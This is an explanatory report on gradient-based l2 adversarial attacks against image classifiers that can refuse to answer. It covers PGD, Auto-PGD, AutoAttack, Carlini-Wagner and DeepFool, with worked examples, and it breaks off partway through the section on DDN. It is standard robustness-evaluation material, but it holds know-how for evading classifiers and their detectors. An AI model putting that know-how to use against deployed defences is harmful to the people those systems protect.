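# Gradient-based l2 attacks on classifiers that can refuse to answer

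## What are an l2 adversarial example and a classifier that can refuse?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. Researchers search for such changes to measure how robust a classifier is. Some classifiers defend against adversarial examples with a reject option, which lets them give no label for an input that looks suspicious. An attack on such a classifier must get it to accept the altered picture as well as label it wrongly.

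Two papers from 2013 gave the subject its present form. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, fixed a maximum distance from the original input and looked for the point within it that pushed the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong class. They made a linear classifier label a handwritten "3" as a "7", and got malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead looked for the smallest change, in straight-line length, that made a deep network produce a chosen wrong label. They also introduced the term "adversarial examples". Both formulations are still in use. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort current methods into fixed-budget attacks, which look for the worst input within a given distance,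 and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

### From pixels to a gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three (red, green and blue) in a colour one. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and one step of brightness is 1/255. The classifier uses these values to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest logit.

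Softmax turns logits into numbers that behave like probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If a three-class classifier is shown a picture of a cat and its logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 86.7%. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which here is 5 − 3 = 2. A negative margin means the label is wrong.

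The loss measures the classifier's error on one image as a single number. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true class. For the cat it is 0.14; if the probability of "cat" fell to 1%, it would be 4.6.

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that training adjusts the weights, the network's internal parameters, to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, also computes this gradient,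 using one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### How long is a perturbation?

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. Its l2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

where d is the number of values in the image. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attack may use. The altered image x + δ must also remain a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

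An l2 budget limits the overall size of a change to an image, but the attacker can distribute that change across the colour values in any way. With ε = 0.5, the attacker may move one value by half its full range, 25 values by 0.1 each, or every value very slightly. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the first two but allows every value to move by eight brightness steps. On a small image of 3,072 values, such a change has an l2 length of 1.74, which exceeds 0.5. Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so a result under one norm doesn't carry over to the other.

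A perturbation's direction matters more than its length. Suppose a logit were a weighted sum of those 3,072 values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Random noise with an l2 length of 0.5 would typically shift the logit by about 0.005, since most of its contributions cancel. A perturbation of the same length that follows the signs of the weights would shift it by about 0.28, which is 55 times as much. This factor is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that real networks behave linearly enough for this accumulation of tiny changes to explain adversarial examples. The gap between noise and a directed change is also large in practice. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly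 readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations roughly one sixteenth as large, found by optimisation, caused all the digits to be misclassified.

Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes the two smaller ones. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 values). CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels (the 3,072 values above). ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). ImageNet is the hardest of the three to classify. The two networks that *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested on it labelled about 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared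 with 99.4% for Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took its customary CIFAR-10 budgets from the literature: ε = 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. Recent papers still use these values. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tested at l2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) used 8/255. An l2 budget is easier to picture when it is spread evenly over the image, which means dividing ε by the square root of the number of values. On CIFAR-10, 0.5 divided by 55.4 is 0.009, or about 2.3/255, so every colour value changes by a little over two brightness steps.

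For ImageNet, RobustBench sets only an l-infinity budget, 4/255. The habit of using ε = 3.0 for l2 comes largely from a set of freely available networks trained to resist l2 perturbations of several sizes. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) lists them at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 and uses 3 for its comparisons. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, also go up to 3.0 on ImageNet but stop at 1 on CIFAR-10 because its images have a lower resolution. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, a budget of 3.0 changes each value by about 2/255. That is slightly less per value than the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 allows, even though the total is six times as large. Interpreting an l2 budget therefore requires knowing the image size, as well as the scale of the pixel values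 (0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on a 0-to-255 scale).

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. They needed an average distortion of 0.0065, about 1.7/255, to make AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label every picture in their sample "ostrich". For a small MNIST network the figure was 0.058, or nearly 15/255, which corresponds to an l2 norm of about 1.6. Larger changes are tolerable on MNIST partly because its images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits through a good deal of grey.

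All of these budgets rest on the judgement that no change of the permitted size alters what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues say this too, and add that resisting small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a rotation or a change of colour can have a large norm and still leave the object recognisable.

### Three ways to build a reject option

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of letting a classifier abstain to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. They distinguish inputs that are ambiguous between classes from inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. They put adversarial examples in the second group, though a perturbed image can easily belong in both.

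Classifiers that can refuse nearly always do so by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), the classifier returns the label if a certainty score is at least t, the rejection threshold, and otherwise returns "don't know". The function that computes the score is called the detector. Some detectors score suspicion instead of certainty, which reverses the inequality. The designs differ in where the score comes from.

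The simplest way to decide when to refuse is to use the classifier's own confidence. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), for example, rejects predictions with a confidence below 0.5. If the toy classifier's threshold is 0.7, the clean cat passes at 86.7%. If a perturbation then moves the logits to 3.5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, the top class becomes "dog", but with a confidence of only 60%, so the classifier gives no label. However, networks are often very confident when they are wrong. One of the MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and its average confidence in those wrong labels was 97.6%, so a threshold of 0.7 would have rejected at most 8% of them.

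A designer can respond by computing better scores. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) attaches support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to several layers of the network. It uses a variety whose scores drop as an input moves away from the training data, and it rejects an image when the highest combined score is too low.

A second design adds a "reject" class. Carlini and Wagner describe a version by Grosse and colleagues, which trains a network on N classes, generates adversarial examples against it, labels them all N + 1, and trains the network again on the enlarged set. This design is similar to a confidence threshold. Sotgiu and colleagues point out that their own threshold is equivalent to an extra class whose score is constant. The score of Grosse's extra class instead varies with the image in a way learned during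 training.

The third design leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate detector. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, a defence that Carlini and Wagner also examined. The detector may still use the classifier's activations, as in *SafetyNet* (2017), which checks them for abnormal patterns. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a fully independent filter works with any existing classifier without retraining it. But the filter can't use information about which inputs are difficult for the classifier, so it often rejects the wrong inputs.

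Researchers don't all agree on what a detector should catch. Most early detectors were meant to catch any adversarial input. But a network trained on adversarial examples labels many of them correctly, more than half on CIFAR-10 according to *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. That paper argues that a detector should instead reject inputs the classifier will get wrong, whether or not they are perturbed.

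With any threshold, the detector wrongly rejects some clean images. The share it rejects is the false positive rate, and designers usually choose the threshold by deciding how large a share they can accept. They run the detector on clean images, rank the scores, and set the threshold so that the chosen share is rejected. Sotgiu and colleagues reject 10% of clean inputs, and *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) allows at most 10%. If 10% are rejected and rejections count as errors, as they do for Sotgiu and colleagues, accuracy without any attack can't exceed 90%.

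A stricter threshold rejects more adversarial examples but also more clean images, so a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested the defences of Grosse and Gong on CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of clean images, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

### Two conditions for the attacker

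Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector itself, and one who knows everything, including the detector's parameters. In this report, a "white-box attacker" is the third kind, who has the classifier, the detector and the threshold, and can compute gradients through all of them. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses "white box" to describe knowledge of the classifier alone and rates knowledge of the detector separately, so an attacker that one paper calls white-box may know nothing about the defence.

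Under that assumption, the attacker wants a δ that stays within the l2 budget and keeps the image valid, while giving x + δ a wrong label and a detector score on the accepting side of the threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) combines both requirements on the output into one condition, that it is neither the true label nor the reject symbol. In the toy example, the perturbation that produced "dog" at 60% fails because the threshold is 0.7. The attacker has to keep changing the image until the logits are, say, 2.5 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck, which puts "dog" at 91%.

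Biggio and colleagues noted that a small shift of the threshold can easily stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary, so a sensible attacker aims for a confident mistake. This is good advice against a confidence threshold, but it can backfire against a separate detector. In the experiments of *SafetyNet*, the adversarial examples with the most confident wrong labels tended to have the most abnormal activations and were easier to detect.

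## How does projected gradient descent search within a fixed l2 distance?

The perturbations with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε form a ball of radius ε around the original image, and a fixed-budget attack searches this ball for the highest loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes short steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the perturbation back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. It is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

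Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that searching within a fixed distance is easier than looking for the smallest perturbation. The ball is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Gradient methods handle convex constraints well, but the set of perturbations that fool a network is not convex.

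### The algorithm line by line

1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point in the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ.
3. Divide g by its l2 length to get a direction u = g/‖g‖₂.
4. Add αu to δ, where α is the step size.
5. If ‖δ‖₂ is now greater than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.
6. Clip the image: raise any value of x + δ below 0 to 0, and lower any value above 1 to 1.

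The attack repeats lines 2 to 6 for a set number of iterations. It should then return the best point it visited, which may not be the last. Cinà and colleagues point out that many existing implementations return the last point instead.

The norm determines line 3. A short step changes the loss by about the dot product of the step and g, so the best step maximizes this product. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the best step for each norm. Among steps of l2 length α, it is αg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient. If the limit is on the largest change to any single value (the l-infinity norm), the best step is α·sign(g), which moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. With g = (3, 4) and α = 1, the l2 step is (0.6, 0.8) and raises the loss by about 5. The l-infinity step is (1, 1) and raises it by about 7, but its l2 length is 1.41.

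Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive both steps from a single formula. For a limit ε on the l_p norm, entry i of the step is

ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p grows towards infinity, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0, and only the sign remains. The l2 step therefore changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, while the sign step changes pixels with small entries as much as those with large ones. The two directions are nearly the same when the gradient is spread evenly over the image, and differ most when a few pixels have much larger entries than the rest.

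Dividing by the gradient's length also makes α a distance in the same units as ε. Without this division, the same α could produce a large step on one image and a negligible one on another.

### A worked example

Take an image of two pixels, both mid-grey (0.5), and let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to them, so the search starts at the origin. The margin is

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2,

the budget is ε = 0.5 and the step size is 0.3. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive, so the attacker uses minus the margin as the loss. The gradient of the margin is (3, 4) everywhere. Its length is 5, and the direction that lowers the margin fastest is (−0.6, −0.8).

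The first step reaches (−0.18, −0.24). Its length is 0.3, so it lies inside the ball and needs no projection. The margin there is −0.54 − 0.96 + 2 = 0.5, so the label is still correct. The second step reaches (−0.36, −0.48), whose length of 0.6 exceeds the budget. Line 5 multiplies it by 0.5/0.6, which gives (−0.3, −0.4). The margin is now −0.9 − 1.6 + 2 = −0.5, so the label flips. Both pixels are still valid, at 0.2 and 0.1.

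A third step would reach (−0.48, −0.64), and projection would return it to (−0.3, −0.4). *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes an idealised projected search that moves continuously. It stops only where the gradient is zero, or on the surface of the ball where the gradient points straight outwards. The search in this example stops for the second reason, and because the margin is linear, the stopping point is the best one in the ball. A network's loss is curved, so a stopping point may be only a local maximum, or a saddle point from which the loss still rises in some direction.

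### When projection and clipping interfere

Lines 5 and 6 together always produce an allowed image. The original image is already valid, so clipping can't lengthen the perturbation and push the result back out of the ball. Reversing the two operations also produces an allowed image. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that, for the l2 norm, neither order generally gives the exact projection, which is the allowed point nearest to where the step landed. For l-infinity, both orders do, because the budget and the pixel range both limit individual values.

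A small change to the example shows how this can make an attack fail. Suppose the second pixel starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, so that x₂ can't go below −0.2. Running the six lines as before brings the margin to 0.66, then 0.25, then 0.08, and it levels off at about 0.007 without becoming negative. In each iteration, line 5 shrinks both changes to fit the budget, and line 6 then removes some of the change to the second pixel. As a result, the change to the first pixel gets stuck at about −0.398, although the budget would allow −0.458. The margin at (−0.458, −0.2) is −0.17, so the search misses an adversarial example. It would have found one with a step size of 0.1, or by clipping before scaling.

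The exact projection avoids the problem. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attacker can compute it by dividing the whole perturbation by a single number and then clipping. If clipping alone brings the perturbation within the budget, no division is necessary. Otherwise, the attacker needs the number that makes the clipped perturbation exactly ε long, and can find it by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. In the example, the attack with exact projection flips the label on the third step.

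On real images, the effect of this depends on the budget. Croce and Hein studied the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, where a typical CIFAR-10 budget is 12. They found that projecting and then clipping kept the attack from reaching part of the allowed set, and that the exact projection improved almost every attack they tried. They expect a smaller effect for l2 at the usual budget of 0.5. The effect is probably larger on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and l2 budgets are bigger.

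### From one step to many

The main parts of the algorithm date from 2013, when Biggio and colleagues described an attack that took steps along a gradient of unit length and projected the result back whenever it went beyond the maximum distance. Their objective could also include a "mimicry" term, which drew the search towards regions with many legitimate training samples. They added it because plain descent could end in a flat region far from any data, where the classifier's score was unreliable and the sample might not evade the classifier.

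Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to one step in 2014. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear and jumps to x + ε·sign(g). For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this gives exactly the worst perturbation in the l-infinity ball. With ε = 0.25, it raised a logistic regression classifier's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an l2 counterpart that uses the normalised gradient. In the original two-pixel example, one l2 step of length 0.5 would land on (−0.3, −0.4).

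Many deep networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than one in a random direction. The gradient at the starting point can therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves farther away in the ball. This finding also counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, though FGSM still works often enough to be useful.

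The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The "basic iterative method" of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moved every pixel value by one brightness level per step and clipped the result to within ε of the original. With ε set to eight levels, it took ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a long-established optimisation method, and started it from random points within ε of the original. They also trained networks on the adversarial examples it found, a defence called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

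The gap between one-step attacks and PGD can be far wider. Mehouachi and Jabari describe networks that learned to resist one-step attacks during training and then collapsed under PGD. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this happened with l-infinity training, but l2 training remained stable. Surviving a one-step attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness under either norm.

### Which loss should the attack raise?

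The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label changes abruptly and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smooth stand-in. Cross-entropy is the obvious choice because the network was trained with it. For a network with logits z, softmax probabilities p and true class y, its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

If the network assigns the right answer a probability p_y close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes, which is called saturation. Dividing the gradient by its length compensates when the gradient is small, but not when the computer has rounded it to zero, because a zero vector has no direction.

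Rescaling the logits is enough to cause this. If we treat the two-pixel example as a two-class network and multiply its logits by 100, every image keeps its label, but the margin at the start rises from 2 to 200, and the probability of the wrong class falls from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual single-precision arithmetic rounds this probability to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero and the attack never moves.

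Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence that behaved this way. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.3%. Their cross-entropy attack, under an l-infinity budget, lowered it only to 79.7%, while an attack with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack was enough to make plain PGD's result much more accurate.

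Minus the margin avoids saturation, because its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. It does depend on the scale of the logits, however, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle still disrupt it. They propose the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides minus the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

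For the picture of a cat with logits 5, 3 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three logits are multiplied by 100. After the perturbation that changed the logits to 3.5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, the DLR is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The DLR requires at least three classes.

On 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, Croce and Hein's attack left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the DLR. On individual networks, the margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. For networks trained against l2 attacks, they describe the difference between the losses as small. This may be due more to those particular networks than to the norm, since the arithmetic of saturation doesn't depend on how the attacker measures distance.

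Cross-entropy was the most effective of these losses against defences that add randomness. With such defences, an input that is barely misclassified on one run may be classified correctly on the next, and raising cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class.

### Restarts and targets

If PGD stops at a poor local maximum, it may do better from a different starting point. With random restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points in the ball and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with 40 steps from one start, its accuracy was 93.2%. Using 20 starts reduced this to 90.4%, and 20 starts of 100 steps each reduced it to 89.3%.

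They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, where the later, stronger tests by Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST. The conjecture is unreliable for defences that damage the gradients.

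The search can also have a different goal. The runs described so far are untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted run, the attacker chooses a class t and raises its score relative to that of the true class. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse two breeds of sled dog. To get more striking errors, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and got mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

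Running several targeted attacks and accepting any success often finds more errors than an untargeted attack, even though hitting one particular target is harder than causing any error. This is presumably because each target sends the search in a different direction. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with untargeted DLR attacks from five random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted runs left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. In the case with the largest gap, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted runs. The gains at the usual l2 budgets were smaller, between 0.4 and 2.6 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

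### Auto-PGD chooses its own step size

PGD with a fixed step size can overshoot or move too slowly. Croce and Hein found that its loss typically levels off after a few iterations, so more iterations achieve little, and that the best step size varies between networks. In their variant, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of iterations.

It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and decides at a series of checkpoints whether to halve it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these holds:

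- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. It explores the ball with long steps early on, then refines the best result with shorter ones.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum. It computes an ordinary projected step, then moves by 75% of that step plus 25% of its previous move, and projects again. This smooths the path while the steps are still large.

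Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three fixed step sizes, giving every method the same number of iterations and restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 l-infinity networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It was also most often the best method on the l2 networks. Most of the cases where it lost were to PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, on defences that made the gradients unreliable. Steps that long amount to an informed random search, which can work better than following the gradient closely when the gradient is misleading.

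### AutoAttack combines four searches

Even a well-tuned attack can fail completely on a particular defence. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with the same settings for every network:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, from one start.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR, aimed at nine classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes.
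- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The first three use 100 iterations per run. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that don't use randomness. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. AutoAttack needed a variety of attacks, because three of its four each left accuracy at least 59 points higher than the best attack did on some network. The fourth, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, was never more than 12 points worse than the best.

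The reductions were much smaller for l2. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1 to 3.9 points at ε = 0.5, and that of an ImageNet network by 6.8 points at ε = 3. On all six networks, the targeted DLR attack alone lowered accuracy as much as the full set did, so the other three attacks succeeded on no additional images. Later work has found stronger attacks, and Cinà and colleagues have measured the difference.

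AutoAttack was designed for classifiers that always answer. None of its four attacks is built to evade a detector, and Bryniarski and colleagues note that automated attacks like it are difficult to apply to defences that have one.

### A failed search proves nothing about robustness

Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier on the altered image, but a failed attack shows only that this search, with this loss, step size and number of starts, didn't find an adversarial example. In the modified two-pixel example, there was an adversarial example that PGD would not have reached however long it ran. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested had 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the targeted DLR loss, under the same budget.

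Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. A surprisingly high figure is a reason to doubt the attack first. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only against l-infinity attacks, still had quite good accuracy under l2 PGD at ε = 4.5, a distance at which they thought the altered digits could confuse people. A failed search is at least as likely an explanation as a network that reads digits better than a person would.

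Proving that no adversarial example exists requires a mathematical argument that covers the whole ball. This is easy for a linear classifier. In the original two-pixel example, the lowest margin within distance ε is 2 − 5ε, so with a budget of 0.3 it is 0.5 and no perturbation can flip the label. Deep networks rarely allow such a simple calculation, but some have a verified lower bound on their accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proof that its accuracy could not fall below 93.32% within an l-infinity budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so the true worst-case accuracy is between those two figures.

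## How do attacks find the smallest l2 perturbation?

Instead of searching within a fixed ε, a minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to x + δ having a wrong label and all its values lying between 0 and 1.

In the two-pixel example, the decision boundary is the straight line where the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 is zero. The point on it nearest to the origin is (−0.24, −0.32), at a distance of 2/5 = 0.4, and the label flips just beyond it. PGD with a budget of 0.5 stopped at (−0.3, −0.4), a perturbation that fools the classifier but is 25% longer than necessary.

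Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* why finding the smallest perturbation is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. PGD's constraints apply to the perturbation itself, so the attack can enforce them by rescaling and clipping. Here the constraint applies to the network's prediction, and no simple projection takes an image to the nearest misclassified one. The misclassified images may also form several regions, and an attack that reaches one may never find a nearer one, so the length it returns is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation.

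Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, divide gradient-based methods for finding the smallest perturbation into three families. Some replace the constraint with a penalty, some move along the decision boundary, and some run projected gradient descent while changing the radius.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a penalty

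Carlini and Wagner introduced the best-known penalty attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Its untargeted form is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + C · max(m(x + δ), −κ),

where m is the margin, C sets the weight of the penalty, and κ is usually zero. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty, but theirs was based on cross-entropy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains the advantage of the margin: once the label is wrong, the penalty is constant at zero, and the attack simply reduces the distance. Cross-entropy would keep rewarding more confident mistakes.

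The attack also avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel value. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. However, a small change to w at w = 3 has about a hundredth of the effect it has at w = 0, which may slow the search on images that are mostly black and white.

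Choosing C takes the most computation. In the two-pixel example, the best perturbation of length r has a margin of 2 − 5r, so the attack minimises r² + C(2 − 5r) until the label flips. With C = 0.1, the minimum is at r = 0.25, where the margin is still 0.75 and the attack fails. Any C above 0.16 moves the minimum to the boundary, at r = 0.4. But with C = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, one plain gradient step would cover about 0.5 and could go well past the boundary. Rony and colleagues describe the same problem on real networks, where the attack finds no adversarial example if C is too small and adds more noise than necessary if C is too large.

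The best value of C also differs from image to image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore uses a binary search, lowering C after a success, raising it after a failure, and repeating the whole optimisation each time. With the usual nine values of C and up to 10,000 iterations for each, it needed about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST and more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images.

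Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the wrong class's logit is higher than every other logit by at least κ. With κ = 1, the smallest perturbation in the example has length 0.6 instead of 0.4. A classifier that can refuse usually rejects a point on the boundary because the point's two highest logits are almost equal, so the longer perturbation can be worthwhile.

### DeepFool steps to the nearest linear boundary

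DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015, has no constant to tune. It treats every logit as linear around the current image. The boundary between the true class y and another class i then lies at a distance of

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖₂.

DeepFool calculates this distance for each wrong class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The nearest boundary may not be the one for the second-highest class. For the cat picture with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, suppose the denominator is 5 for dog and 20 for truck. The truck boundary is then 4/20 = 0.2 away, which is closer than the dog boundary at 2/5 = 0.4.

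In the two-pixel example, the linear approximation is exact, so a single step reaches (−0.24, −0.32). Implementations usually overshoot slightly to make sure the label changes. Overshooting by 2% gives a perturbation of length 0.408 and a margin of −0.04.

On a real network, the boundary is curved and the steps may change direction, so their sum can be longer than necessary. Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD* that DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds and doesn't try to shorten the perturbation. It doesn't enforce the pixel range either. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool needed only about 25 gradient computations to reach a median perturbation of 0.150, close to the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.145. On a larger undefended network, however, accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 38.3% under DeepFool and 0.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.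 A defence tested only with DeepFool could therefore look stronger than it is.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, also approximates the boundary as linear. It accounts for the pixel range when it computes the nearest point, and adds a step biased towards the original image to reduce the perturbation's norm.

### DDN separates direction from length

Rony and colleagues designed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) to avoid both the search over C and DeepFool's early stop. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation. Its length depends on whether the current image fools the classifier. Each iteration has four steps:

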